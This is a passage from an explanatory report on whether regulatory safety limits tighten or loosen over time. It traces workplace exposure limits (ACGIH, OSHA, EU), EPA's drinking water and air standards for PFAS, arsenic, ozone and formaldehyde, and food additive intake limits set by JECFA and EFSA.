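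This helps explain why workplace limits didn't rise as the benchmark predicts. The benchmark assumes a limit with a margin for uncertainty, and many TLVs had little or none. The 1977 limit for vinyl chloride was a tenth of a concentration that gave animals cancer, while ACGIH said it traditionally used factors of 100 to 1,000 for carcinogens. When a limit starts at or above the level where people are already being harmed, better research usually leads to a lower limit.

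### The committee's defence

Stokinger, who chaired the committee for many years, thought industrial experience was the best kind of evidence. In a 1968 paper that Roach and Rappaport quote, he argued that a decade or two of it gave reliable data for "realistic" limits. With such data, he argued, large safety factors were unnecessary and would lead to "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes". Twenty years later he maintained that in more than 40 years "there has been no instance of serious health effects" among people whose exposures had stayed at or below the TLVs.

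Stokinger's point about safety factors was reasonable, since direct evidence from workers removes the need to extrapolate from rats. But experience only helps if someone looks for the right illness for long enough, and the early X-ray limits had the same weakness. His claim about serious effects is also hard to reconcile with the leukaemia deaths at Dow.

In 1991, ACGIH began publishing a new edition of the reasons for its limits. It responded to critics by removing the references to unpublished company material, but Castleman and Ziem found that it had mostly left the limits alone. For 85% of the substances whose reasons it rewrote that year, nobody had scrutinised the limit itself in the previous five years. They accused ACGIH of hiding corporate influence instead of eliminating it.

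ACGIH has since changed its stated policy. Its *Operations Manual TLV CS* (2021) calls for peer-reviewed evidence wherever possible and a balanced, unbiased process. ACGIH has kept its old assurance that TLVs protect nearly all workers, but its *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* also warns that they "will not adequately protect all workers". *The TLV Journey*, by Susan Arnold, then ACGIH's chair, and Illies, acknowledges that early committees turned to the judgement of industry professionals when they lacked data. It says that the committee does not consider technical or economic feasibility, and attributes the later reductions, some of them a hundredfold, to better data.

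Outsiders still have difficulty checking the limits. *ACGIH Threshold Limit Values (TLVs) established from 2008-2018 lack consistency and transparency* examined the studies behind 145 TLVs and could not independently substantiate any of them from the published data. Scientific journals are partly responsible, because the papers they publish rarely include raw data. Being unable to verify a limit doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

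### How US law froze

Congress created OSHA in 1970 and gave it two years to adopt existing federal and industry standards without the usual procedures. Since federal contractors already had to follow the 1968 TLVs, OSHA adopted almost the whole list. This quickly gave most American workers their first enforceable limits, but it also turned a list that was expected to be revised every year into law that OSHA could change only through a long formal process.

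OSHA's first attempts to improve on the list dealt with one hazard at a time. In 1978 it lowered the benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. The petroleum industry sued, and the Supreme Court threw out the new limit in 1980. The court held that OSHA first had to show that the existing limit posed a significant risk, and gave a 1 in 1,000 chance of death as an example. OSHA then quantified the cancer risk and issued the same 1 ppm limit in 1987. The ruling left benzene workers under the 10 ppm limit for another seven years.

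At that pace, updating hundreds of limits would have taken centuries, so in 1989 OSHA tried to update them all at once. It issued new limits for 376 substances, taking about 350 of them from the 1987 TLVs. The Chemical Manufacturers Association supported the rule. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the government's research body, objected that the limits for 98 of the substances were too weak. NIOSH had published recommended limits for 59 of these, and OSHA's limits were typically 2.5 times as high as NIOSH's and in one case 1,000 times as high. OSHA also left out 42 substances for which NIOSH had recommended a limit, only because ACGIH had not set one.

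Other industry groups challenged the rule, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 1992. The court required OSHA to show, for each substance, that the risk was significant and that employers could feasibly meet the new limit. The tightened limits went back to their earlier values, and substances that had gained their first limit in 1989 lost it. This was erosion, since nobody had learned that any of the chemicals was safer than previously thought. The judges were ruling on whether OSHA had proved its case, and OSHA had copied hundreds of limits from a private list without examining each one. But the older limits came from the same list and had even less science behind them.

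The freeze's effect was still visible in 2004. Of the 18 lists that Schenk and colleagues compared, OSHA's had the highest average level, about 75% above ACGIH's and more than two and a half times Poland's. Few substances had escaped the freeze by the early 1990s. Rappaport counted only 12 limits that OSHA had developed from scratch.

### Europe's recent cuts

The European Union sets two kinds of workplace chemical limit, indicative and binding. Member states must take an indicative limit into account when setting their own, but may choose a higher or lower figure. National limits may not be higher than a binding limit, which reflects cost and technical feasibility as well as health.

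For a long time, the EU may have pushed workplace limits upward. Schenk and colleagues looked at 88 substances for which European limits differed, and found that the EU's limit matched the highest for 47 and the lowest for 19. National limits were also moving closer to the EU's. A country that copied the EU list would usually have ended up with weaker limits, and Schenk and colleagues warned that this could reverse the long downward trend.

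More recently, the EU has made large cuts to binding limits for substances that cause cancer or harm reproduction. By one estimate, exposure at work causes 8% of cancers in the EU. The changes for lead, asbestos and benzene leave the EU with stricter limits than the US for all three:

| Substance | Earlier EU limit | New EU limit | US legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, micrograms per cubic metre | 150 | 30 | 50 |
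| Asbestos, fibres per cubic centimetre | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Benzene, ppm | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

A 2024 directive lowered the lead limit and moved lead into the EU's stricter law on carcinogens and reproductive hazards, according to OSHwiki, an encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency. Before the EU makes a cut like this, its chemicals agency assesses the science, and a committee of governments, employers and unions gives its opinion. The EU phased in the benzene limit, with an interim limit of 0.5 ppm from 2024 to 2026.

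The US limits in this table are among the few that OSHA wrote itself, outside the frozen list, and they were stricter than ACGIH's when OSHA issued them. Even where OSHA has tightened a limit, it has not revisited it for decades.

### What workers actually breathe

Exposure has often fallen much faster than the limits. Of about 700 sets of measurements from industries around the world, 78% showed exposure falling over time. Among those, the median fall was 8% a year, enough to halve exposure in a little over eight years. At their 1995–2005 pace, ACGIH's limits would take 45 years to halve.

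The two rates cover different substances and periods, so the comparison is only rough. Workplaces that measure exposure and publish the results may also be better run than the rest. Still, the gap suggests that exposure can fall while the legal limit stays the same. Firms replace old machinery, enclose processes or stop using a solvent for reasons unrelated to limits. They may also respond to unenforceable limits. Paustenbach and colleagues report that large American companies usually reduced concentrations in line with expected changes in TLVs or OSHA limits.

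Exposure rose in the other 22% of the data sets, slightly more slowly than it fell in the rest. Limits matter most in workplaces like these. If the legal limit is still the 1968 figure, exposure can rise a long way before an employer breaks the law, even if the average workplace became cleaner long ago.

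## Did limits for chemicals in air and drinking water get stricter?

US limits for several well-known pollutants in air and water have become much stricter. The drinking water limit for PFOA, an industrial chemical, was 400 parts per trillion (ppt) in 2009 and is now 4. The limit for arsenic fell by four fifths in 2001. But EPA loosened its ozone standard in 1979 (it later reversed the change), and in December 2025 it proposed raising the amount of formaldehyde it considers safe to breathe. It is also trying to delay or withdraw parts of its rule on PFOA and related chemicals.

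### Four sets of numbers for PFOA and PFOS

PFOA and PFOS belong to PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals used in nonstick coatings, food wrappers and firefighting foam. People call PFAS "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down. EPA has issued four sets of values for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water. One part per trillion is a nanogram per litre.

| Year | Type of value | PFOA, ppt | PFOS, ppt | Main basis |
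|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Provisional advisory | 400 | 200 | Mice and monkeys, short-term exposure |
| 2016 | Lifetime advisory | 70 combined | 70 combined | Mice and rats, lifetime exposure |
| 2022 | Interim advisory | 0.004 | 0.02 | Children's response to vaccines |
| 2024 | Enforceable limit | 4.0 | 4.0 | Lowest level that laboratories can reliably measure |

By 2009, EPA had found PFAS in sewage sludge spread on farmland in Alabama and needed safety limits quickly. EPA's *Provisional Health Advisories for Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctane Sulfonate (PFOS)* (2009) explains that provisional values respond to "an urgent or rapidly developing situation" and will change as information arrives. EPA based the limits on animal studies because studies of people were inconclusive.

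For PFOA, it chose a study of pregnant mice and started from 0.46 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, a cautious estimate of the dose that enlarged the mothers' livers. It divided this by 10 for differences among people and by 3 for differences in sensitivity between mice and people. It then divided by 81, because people take 3.8 years to get rid of half the PFOA in their bodies and female mice take 17 days. EPA assumed a 10 kg child who drinks a litre of water a day and gets a fifth of their PFOA from it:

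0.46 × 10 × 0.2 ÷ (10 × 3 × 81 × 1) ≈ 0.0004 mg per litre, or 400 ppt

For PFOS, EPA started from a dose of 0.03 mg/kg that had not harmed monkeys over six months. Monkeys keep PFOS in their bodies longer than mice keep PFOA, so the last factor was 13 instead of 81. The result was 154 ppt, which EPA rounded up to 200.

The divisor of 2,430 (10 × 3 × 81) was less cautious than it looks, because the 81 only corrected for how PFOA builds up in people. The allowance for uncertainty was 30. The calculation also covered only short-term exposure to a chemical that stays in the body for years. EPA told residents of two Alabama counties that the levels in their public water, all below 40 ppt, were not of concern. A level just under 40 ppt would be almost ten times today's limit.

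The 2016 advisory was lower largely because EPA changed its assumptions. According to The Intercept (2016), the old values assumed that people drank contaminated water for weeks or months, while the new one assumed a lifetime. For PFOA, EPA went back to the same mouse study but looked at the offspring instead of the mothers' livers. Even at the lowest dose, some of the pups' bones had developed less and the males had reached puberty early. For PFOS it used a study in which rat pups weighed less than normal. EPA arrived at a safe intake of 20 nanograms per kilogram a day for each chemical. It then assumed a nursing mother who drinks 0.054 litres of water per kilogram of body weight:

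20 × 0.2 ÷ 0.054 ≈ 74 ppt, rounded to 70

In June 2022, EPA made a far larger change, cutting the values to 0.004 ppt for PFOA and 0.02 ppt for PFOS, as JD Supra's *Advisories Apply to PFOA, PFOS, GenX and PFBS* reports. This time it relied on studies of people. Children in the Faroe Islands with more of these chemicals in their blood produced fewer antibodies after vaccination, and European food regulators had already based an intake limit on this effect. EPA's safe intake of PFOA fell from 20 nanograms per kilogram a day to 0.0015. Scientists disagree about how often a somewhat weaker antibody response makes a child ill, so part of this cut depends on what counts as harm.

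Fox Rothschild's *EPA Issues New Drinking Water Health Advisory Levels for PFOA, PFOS, PFBS* (2022) notes that EPA called the new values "interim". EPA's science advisers were still reviewing the analysis. In the final assessments of 2024, the safe intake for PFOA rose to 0.03 nanograms, twenty times the 2022 figure, and the safe intake for PFOS rose to about 13 times its 2022 figure. Under the 2022 formula, these changes would have raised the advisories to roughly 0.09 ppt for PFOA and 0.3 ppt for PFOS. The benchmark predicts this kind of upward revision, but it had no effect on the legal limit because EPA was by then basing its health goal on cancer.

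### Why the legal limit stopped at 4

The Safe Drinking Water Act requires an unenforceable health goal and an enforceable limit for each pollutant. The limit must be as close to the goal as is feasible. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s PFAS Drinking Water Regulation* (2026) explains that EPA sets the goal at zero when a chemical may cause cancer and EPA cannot identify a safe dose. EPA set zero goals for PFOA and PFOS, and set both limits at 4.0 parts per trillion because laboratories cannot reliably measure lower concentrations.

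The drinking water threshold for PFOA rose a thousandfold, from 0.004 ppt in the 2022 advisory to 4 ppt in the 2024 limit. Protection still increased, because water suppliers could ignore the advisory but have to obey the limit. Inspectors could not have enforced a limit of 0.004 ppt.

A limit like this depends on the instruments available. In a national survey between 2013 and 2015, laboratories had to report PFOA only at 20 ppt or more and PFOS only at 40 ppt or more. If EPA had applied the same reasoning then, the limits would probably have been several times higher. Better instruments could justify lower limits, and the law requires EPA to review each standard at least every six years.

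The 2024 rule also covered four related chemicals. It set limits of 10 ppt each for PFHxS, PFNA and a group known as GenX. It also limited mixtures of these three and PFBS, by dividing each chemical's concentration by its own safe level and adding up the results. The total, rounded to a whole number, may not exceed 1. Water with 8 ppt of PFHxS and 9 ppt of PFNA would break the rule even though each chemical is below its own limit, because 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, which rounds to 2.

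Before the rule, EPA estimated that about 4,300 water systems would have to act. Sampling reported by January 2026 raised the figure to about 5,300, or 8% of the systems covered. EPA put the annual cost at about $1.5 billion. It also projected 9,614 fewer deaths over the following decades, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

### The rule against weakening a standard

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, any revision of a standard must "maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons". Lawyers call this an anti-backsliding provision. According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA may still raise a limit if new science shows that a higher limit would protect people just as well, but not because compliance costs too much.

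The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, hears all challenges to these standards. In 2003 it accepted EPA's view that the provision requires any revision to maintain the protection the current limit "actually provides". In 2023 it went further in a case about perchlorate, a chemical used in rocket fuel. EPA had decided in 2011 to regulate perchlorate but changed its mind in 2020. The court held that EPA had no power to withdraw a final decision to regulate, even though the agency cited new data.

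If EPA can't easily undo a standard, it has more reason to hesitate before issuing one, and the Congressional Research Service notes that people may be exposed for longer during the delay. Perchlorate still had no federal limit in 2023, twelve years after EPA decided it needed one.

### The retreat since May 2025

On 14 May 2025, EPA said it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but give water suppliers until 2031 to meet them, instead of 2029. It also said it would rescind the limits for the other four chemicals, for a procedural reason. In 2023, EPA had proposed to regulate these chemicals and proposed their limits at the same time. It now says the law requires it to take public comment and make a final decision to regulate a chemical before it proposes a limit.

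EPA first asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the four limits without a full hearing. The court refused on 21 January 2026 because the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action", according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Denies EPA Bid to Drop Four PFAS Drinking Water Limits* (2026). The court also ordered EPA to list any parts of its earlier brief that the agency no longer stood by (D.C. Circuit, 2026). In March, the court refused a request to separate the four limits from the rest of the case and put them on hold.

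EPA then turned to its own rulemaking powers and published two proposals in May 2026. EPA's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026) says that the agency has not reassessed its findings on health, and does not invite comments on them. It gives two reasons why the anti-backsliding provision should not stand in the way:

- The provision covers revisions of lawful standards, and these were unlawful from the start. When a court strikes down an unlawful standard, nobody calls that backsliding.
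- No supplier has to meet the limits until 2029, so they protect nobody yet. Removing them leaves people exactly as protected as they are today.

Under the second argument, the provision would barely protect new standards. Suppliers usually get three to five years to comply, and during that time EPA could cancel any limit for any reason. If it kept postponing the deadline, the limit would never gain protection. The first argument is stronger, but it would let EPA decide that its own rule was illegal while a court is considering the question. It also fits poorly with the perchlorate ruling, which EPA says covers changes of mind based on new science, not corrections of legal errors. On that reading, EPA would have less freedom to reconsider a limit if it had learned something new about the chemical than if it had not.

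The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC 2026), an environmental group, argues that both the provision and the perchlorate ruling forbid the withdrawal. Lee Zeldin, who runs EPA, replies that a court might throw the limits out later and that "we can lose years" if it does. He says in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Plan Would Revoke Limits on Four PFAS in Drinking Water* that new limits might even be stricter. That is possible, but EPA has not committed to any new limits.

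EPA expects withdrawal to save only $11.6 million a year, less than 1% of the rule's cost, and to lose $6.7 million in benefits. The savings are small because most suppliers with too much PFHxS also have too much PFOA or PFOS and will need filters anyway. EPA estimated that only 3 systems would have to act because of PFHxS alone. The $11.6 million leaves out the other chemicals, and a rougher estimate of the savings that includes them is about $82 million. The $6.7 million covers only the benefit from PFOA and PFOS that filters installed for PFHxS would also have removed, not any benefit from removing PFHxS itself.

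The second proposal concerns the deadline. The 2024 rule had already given suppliers the two extra years that the law allows for construction, so EPA proposes a national system of exemptions instead. A supplier could claim one for reasons such as cost, trouble buying equipment or a shortage of operators. EPA asks whether up to 12 ppt of either chemical, three times the limit, is an acceptable risk in the meantime. Suppliers above 12 ppt could still qualify if they took other measures, such as alternative water supplies, filter jugs or public education.

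The proposed extension would be erosion, because it would allow two more years of exposure above the limit without any finding that PFOA or PFOS is safer than EPA thought. Zeldin defends it by saying that a deadline suppliers "cannot physically meet" protects nobody. That may be true for some small towns, and the law already let states exempt suppliers case by case.

Water suppliers are suing EPA over the rule, but they don't want the court to strike it down. In February, two of their associations asked the court to send the rule back to EPA but leave it in force while EPA reconsiders, to avoid disrupting work already under way, according to WaterWorld's *Water sector weighs in on legal challenge to EPA PFAS rule* (2026). In August, the same court upheld EPA's separate decision to list PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under the law on contaminated sites. Defenders of the drinking water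 rule cited this decision six days later, Pillsbury reports.

The court scheduled oral argument for 18 September 2026 (Smith, *Oral Arguments in Lawsuit Challenging EPA’s PFAS Rule Set for Sept. 18*, 2026). EPA had taken public comments on both of its proposals until 20 July (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *PFAS in Drinking Water*, 2026). In late October, EPA announced a strategy to promote technology for dealing with PFAS (Merino, *EPA unveils effort to boost tech to handle ‘forever chemicals’*, 2026), which would weaken the case for more time if it made treatment cheaper.

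So far, the anti-backsliding provision has held where it most clearly applies. In May 2025, EPA spoke of a less stringent rule for certain PFAS, but it has not proposed raising any of the numerical limits. Instead, it has sought to change the deadline and challenged the legality of the limits, where it is less certain that the provision applies.

### Arsenic and WHO's provisional values

The limit for arsenic took much longer to tighten. In 1942 the US Public Health Service set it at 50 micrograms per litre (50,000 ppt), based more on the risk of poisoning than of cancer. Twenty years later it advised suppliers to stay below 10 micrograms where they could, but kept 50 as the mandatory limit. EPA adopted 50 as an "interim" standard in 1975 and kept it for about 25 years.

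By then there was evidence that 50 was too high. A large study in Taiwan had linked arsenic in well water to skin cancer in 1968, and later research there also linked it to bladder and lung cancer. Congress eventually set a deadline for a new standard. In 1999 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences said the existing limit did not protect the public and that EPA should lower it as soon as possible.

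In January 2001, EPA cut the limit to 10 micrograms. It judged that suppliers could reach 3, but that the extra benefits would not justify the cost. The law lets EPA weigh cost when it first tightens a limit, but EPA can't use cost to loosen the limit later. The incoming Bush administration suspended the new rule in March and asked the academy to look again. The panel reported that the cancer risk was higher than EPA had estimated, and the administration kept the limit at 10. Suppliers had until 2006 to comply.

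The panel's figures implied that more than 3 in 1,000 people who drank water with 10 micrograms per litre all their lives would get bladder or lung cancer from it, far above the one in 100,000 that WHO normally accepts. WHO had made the same cut, from 50 to 10, in 1993, when it set its provisional guideline at what was feasible. It estimated that 10 micrograms carried an added skin cancer risk of 6 in 10,000. To meet its usual standard, it would have needed a limit of about 0.17 micrograms.

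WHO took a similar approach to PFAS in September 2022, when it drafted provisional values of 100 ppt each for PFOA and PFOS. It based them on what treatment could achieve because its experts thought the health evidence too uncertain to support a number. EPA's interim advisory for PFOA, issued three months earlier, was 25,000 times lower. Both bodies had access to much the same studies and labelled their values as uncertain, but EPA responded to the uncertainty by choosing a very cautious number rather than one based on feasibility. Many scientists criticised the WHO draft for discounting the evidence of harm.

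### Ozone

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set air standards that protect health with a margin of safety, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when setting them. EPA's first standard for smog, in 1971, allowed 0.08 parts per million (ppm) averaged over an hour. EPA relied heavily on a study of people with asthma in Los Angeles to set that limit.

EPA later decided that this study gave weaker support than it had believed. Experiments in which volunteers breathed ozone while exercising suggested that effects in sensitive people probably began between 0.15 and 0.25 ppm. In 1978 EPA proposed a standard of 0.10 ppm. White House economists objected to the cost, and in 1979 EPA settled on 0.12 ppm. The oil industry sued for a looser standard, and environmentalists sued for a stricter one. The D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's choice in 1981.

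EPA had a scientific reason to reconsider 0.08 ppm, so the first part of the increase was arguably justified. The step from 0.10 to 0.12 ppm is harder to defend, since it left little room below 0.15 ppm and came after pressure over cost. Later experiments found reduced lung function at 0.08 ppm in people who exercised for most of a day. Earlier studies, in which people exercised for only an hour or two, were too short to show this.

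In 1997, 18 years after loosening the ozone standard, EPA returned it to 0.08 ppm, now averaged over eight hours. Because ozone levels rise and fall during the day, the old one-hour standard was roughly equivalent to 0.09 ppm over eight hours, so the effective cut was only about 0.01 ppm. EPA lowered the standard to 0.075 ppm in 2008 and 0.070 ppm in 2015.

A more recent attempt to loosen an air standard failed. In 2024, EPA cut the annual limit for fine soot particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. The Trump administration later asked the D.C. Circuit to throw out the new limit, but the court refused in June 2026 (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*).

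### Formaldehyde

Formaldehyde, a gas that escapes from the glue in plywood, furniture and many other products, can cause leukaemia and cancer of the nose and throat. In an evaluation completed in January 2025, EPA applied the linear no-threshold model, as regulators do for radiation. In December 2025, it proposed to drop the model and nearly double the concentration it considers safe to breathe.

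EPA now reasons that formaldehyde causes cancer only at concentrations high enough to irritate and damage tissue first. If so, there is a safe level, and a limit that prevents irritation also prevents cancer. The chemical industry had argued this for years, and some of EPA's outside reviewers had also questioned the earlier method. The idea is plausible for nasal tumours, which rats develop mainly at concentrations that injure the nose. It is less convincing for leukaemia, because irritation of the nose does not obviously explain a cancer that starts in the bone marrow.

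A better understanding of how a chemical causes cancer could justify a looser limit. But EPA reversed itself within a year, without a major new study of people, and in 2023 a National Academies panel had supported its earlier assessment. Two senior officials in EPA's chemicals office had worked for the industry's main trade association. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but is a reason to want stronger evidence than EPA has offered, particularly on leukaemia.

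## Did limits for food additives and contaminants get stricter or looser?

Limits for food additives have moved in both directions, while limits for contaminants have nearly all become stricter. By early 2026, EFSA had re-evaluated six sweeteners that already had a numerical ADI. It raised four of their limits and kept two. For 15 synthetic colours, it lowered seven limits and kept eight, though it later raised one of the seven above its original value. Tolerable intakes of mercury, PFAS and bisphenol A, a chemical used in packaging, have all fallen. Lead no longer has a tolerable intake because no one has identified a safe amount.

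All ADIs below are in milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day.

### How a temporary ADI works

The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) endorsed the safety factor of 100 in 1957. When it has enough data to conclude that an additive is safe to eat for a few years, but not enough to conclude that it is safe over a lifetime, it can set a temporary ADI. This has a larger safety factor than usual and an expiry date, as FAO/WHO explain. JECFA also lists the studies it still needs. At the deadline, it can remove the extra factor, extend the temporary ADI or withdraw it.

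Steviol glycosides, the sweeteners in the stevia plant, went through this process between 2004 and 2008, as the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand describes in *Steviol glycosides as intense sweeteners* (FSANZ, 2008). Rats had eaten the equivalent of 383 mg/kg of steviol a day for two years without harm, but some studies suggested that the sweeteners lower blood pressure and blood sugar. JECFA therefore added a factor of 2 and asked for studies of people with diabetes and people with normal or low blood pressure.

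With the extra factor: 383 ÷ (100 × 2) ≈ 1.9, rounded to 2

Without it: 383 ÷ 100 ≈ 3.8, rounded to 4

Most of the studies had arrived by JECFA's next review, but one on diabetes had not, so the committee extended the temporary ADI and asked for the results by the end of 2008, according to FAO. In June 2008 it raised the ADI to 4. The rat results were the same as before, and the increase came entirely from removing a precaution that JECFA had said it might remove. This is the clearest case of the rise that the benchmark predicts for a cautious limit.

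The human evidence did not extend far above the new limit. FSANZ concluded that people tolerated up to 11 mg/kg of the sweeteners a day, which contains only about 4 mg/kg of steviol. CSPI (2008), an American consumer group, raised other concerns before the increase could reach national rules. Manufacturers later wanted a higher limit. According to Freyr Solutions' *EU scientific opinion on the extension of steviol glycosides use*, EFSA considered raising the ADI to 6 or 16 mg/kg, which would imply safety factors of about 64 or 24, and found neither justified.

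JECFA still uses temporary ADIs. JECFA's *Summary and conclusions* (2026), from a meeting in June, includes three:

- Monk fruit extract, a sweetener. Rats showed no harm at the highest dose tested, 2,144 mg/kg, and JECFA divided by 200 to get an ADI of 10. It wants a study of whether the offspring of exposed animals can reproduce, by the end of 2029.
- Neohesperidin dihydrochalcone (NHDC), another sweetener. The ADI is 760 ÷ 200 = 3.8, with the same missing study and the same deadline.
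- Sorbitan esters, a group of emulsifiers. Some tests suggested that one of them might damage chromosomes. JECFA made the existing ADI of 25 temporary and asked for more tests by the end of 2027.

If the monk fruit study shows no problem and JECFA goes back to a factor of 100, the ADI will double to about 21 mg/kg a day. Some children could still exceed that limit, because they could consume 38 mg/kg a day under the uses manufacturers have proposed. JECFA has therefore asked for revised uses as well as the study.

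Unusually, the ADI for sorbitan esters became temporary without getting smaller. EFSA had seen data on them that JECFA had not. Until JECFA receives those data or new ones, the temporary status indicates doubt about the ADI without giving consumers extra protection.

### Why most sweetener limits rose

In 2010, the European Union ordered EFSA to re-evaluate every additive approved before 20 January 2009. The programme covers about 315 additives. EFSA had finished 53% of them by November 2017, according to Younes (2017), in *Re-evaluation of food additives in the EU*. It missed its 2020 deadline and has now finished more than 70%, according to EFSA's *Food additives*. These progress figures do not show which way the limits moved, but the individual decisions on sweeteners do:

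| Sweetener | Earlier ADI | EFSA's ADI | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspartame | 40 | 40 | 2013 |
| NHDC | 5 | 20 | 2022 |
| Saccharin | 3.8 | 9 | 2024 |
| Acesulfame K | 9 | 15 | 2025 |
| Neotame | 2 | 10 | 2025 |
| Sucralose | 15 | 15 | 2026 |

One sweetener went the other way. Erythritol had no numerical ADI until 2023, when EFSA set one of 500 because large amounts cause diarrhoea.

Saccharin's limit more than doubled, from 3.8 to 9 mg per kg of body weight per day. The earlier limit is often given as 5, but that figure was for sodium saccharin. In the 1970s, rats that ate large amounts of saccharin developed bladder tumours. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a ban in 1977, but Congress blocked it and required a warning label instead. JECFA halved its ADI to a temporary 2.5 mg per kg the same year.

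Researchers later found that high doses of sodium saccharin cause crystals to form in the urine of male rats. The crystals injure the bladder lining, and tumours can develop as it repeatedly regrows. Human urine has a different composition. JECFA raised its limit back to 5 in 1993, the United States dropped the warning label in 2000, and EFSA's *Re-evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts (E 954)* cites scientific agreement that the tumours are not relevant to people. This loosening, which took 47 years from the first cut, is justified and well supported because scientists can explain why the original evidence was misleading.

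The other increases rest on less dramatic evidence. *Re‐evaluation of neotame (E 961) as food additive* reports that JECFA had based neotame's ADI of 2 on a moderate, reversible rise in a liver enzyme in dogs. The dogs showed no other sign of liver damage, and EFSA instead used a much higher harmless dose from a rat study. For acesulfame K, EFSA adopted a figure that JECFA had used since 1990. Food Business MEA's *EFSA reaffirms safety of Acesulfame K, raises Acceptable Daily Intake* reports that EFSA also checked the sweetener's breakdown products for genetic damage and found no concern.

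Cyclamate shows that a limit does not always rise when one risk turns out to be smaller than feared. The United States banned it in 1969 after rats fed a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin developed bladder tumours. Later studies mostly cleared it of causing cancer, and JECFA set an ADI of 11 in 1982. By then the main concern was cyclohexylamine, which gut bacteria make from cyclamate and which damages rats' testicles.

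Europe's ADI of 11 was temporary. The EU's Scientific Committee on Food, EFSA's predecessor, cut it to 7 when it set a permanent limit in 2000. Some people convert up to 85% of the cyclamate they do not absorb into cyclohexylamine, far more than the committee had assumed, as proe.info's *E952* reports. The committee lowered the limit even though new studies of consumers and exposed workers had found no sign of reproductive harm, according to proe.info's *SCF Opinion on Food Additive E952*. The American ban is still in force.

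### Why many colour limits fell

EFSA started with colours because their assessments were the oldest, a priority set out in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 257/2010* (2010). Among 15 synthetic organic colours that already had a numerical ADI, these seven changed:

| Colour | Earlier ADI | EFSA's new ADI | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinoline Yellow | 10 | 0.5 (2009) | – |
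| Ponceau 4R | 4 | 0.7 (2009) | – |
| Sunset Yellow | 2.5 | 1, temporary (2009) | 4 (2014) |
| Amaranth | 0.8 | 0.15 (2010) | – |
| Brilliant Blue FCF | 10 | 6 (2010) | – |
| Brown HT | 3 | 1.5 (2010) | – |
| Patent Blue V | 15 | 5 (2013) | – |

The EU had already suspended the use of a sixteenth colour, Red 2G, after EFSA decided in 2007 that it could not regard the colour as safe.

Sweeteners and colours went through the same programme under the same rules, and the difference in their results is probably due partly to who supplies the evidence. A company that wants a new additive approved has to submit a full set of studies, but EFSA's *Re-evaluation of food colours* points out that a re-evaluation has no applicant. A few large firms make and sell the intense sweeteners, so they have reason to pay for studies. Many manufacturers produce the old dyes, and any one that paid for an expensive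 study would share the benefit with its competitors. Without new studies, EFSA has to rely on old experiments, add a safety factor for what they left out, or reach no conclusion.

EFSA tightened its limit for Sunset Yellow, then loosened it after new data became available. In 2009, it cut the ADI from 2.5 to a temporary 1 because one study had reported abnormal sperm and changes in behaviour in rats. In 2012, the European Commission lowered the amounts of Sunset Yellow allowed in food, based on the temporary ADI. A newer study did not show the effect on sperm, and in 2014 EFSA raised the ADI to 4.

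EFSA also lowered and then raised its limit for the preservative sorbic acid, but the final limit was below the original. It cut the ADI from 25 to a temporary 3 in 2015, then raised it to 11 in 2019 after considering a new reproduction study, described in *Opinion on the follow-up of the re-evaluation of sorbic acid (E200)*. If only the first and last values are compared, the limit for Sunset Yellow loosened and the limit for sorbic acid tightened. In both cases, though, EFSA lowered the limit because data were missing and raised it once the gap was filled.

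Titanium dioxide, a white pigment, never had a numerical ADI to cut. In 2016, EFSA could not set one because data were limited, but it judged that the amounts people ate posed no health concern (Food Safety Magazine, *EFSA white food coloring chemical poses no consumer health concerns*). In 2021, after reviewing more evidence on very small particles of the pigment, EFSA could no longer rule out that they damage DNA and concluded that titanium dioxide was not safe as a food additive. The EU banned it from food in 2022. JECFA reviewed much the same evidence in 2023 and kept its view that no numerical limit was necessary. The two bodies disagree mainly about how much proof of safety to require, since neither claims that anyone has fallen ill from eating it.

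Committees also set different limits because they choose different starting doses or safety factors. JECFA and the EU committee used the same rat study for an emulsifier made from soya bean oil, according to *Re‐evaluation of oxidised soya bean oil interacted with mono‐ and diglycerides*. The EU committee took 2,500 mg/kg as the harmless dose and divided it by 100 to get a limit of 25 mg/kg, while JECFA took 6,000 and divided it by 200 to get 30. For phosphates, EFSA's 2019 limit is 40 mg/kg, as reported in *Re-evaluation of phosphoric acid–phosphates*, but JECFA decided in June 2026 to keep 70. JECFA accepted EFSA's reduced safety factor of 4 but started from a different dose.

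Some of the largest ADI increases have been for less prominent additives. Dimethyl polysiloxane, which stops frying oil from foaming, had an ADI of 1.5, based on a 1959 study in which the harmless dose was 150 mg/kg, according to *Re‐evaluation of dimethyl polysiloxane (E 900) as a food additive*. In 2020, EFSA raised the ADI to 17, using a study in which rats showed no harm at 1,742 mg/kg. The ADI for sucrose acetate isobutyrate, which keeps flavourings mixed into soft drinks, rose from 10 to 20 in 2016.

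An ADI protects consumers only once governments turn it into limits on what manufacturers may add. JECFA's ADI for the orange colour β-apo-8′-carotenal is 0.3 mg per kg of body weight per day, but toddlers in the EU may consume up to 0.45 mg per kg. In 2019 JECFA recommended reviewing the foods in which international standards permit this colour and the related β-carotenes, and it had to repeat the recommendation in 2026.

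### The provisional list that stayed open

In July 1960, the US Congress required manufacturers to prove that colours were safe before selling them. About 200 colours were already in use and would have become illegal at once, so Congress allowed the FDA to put them on a provisional list while their makers finished testing. The transition was supposed to last two and a half years, but the law let the FDA extend it if this was consistent with public health.

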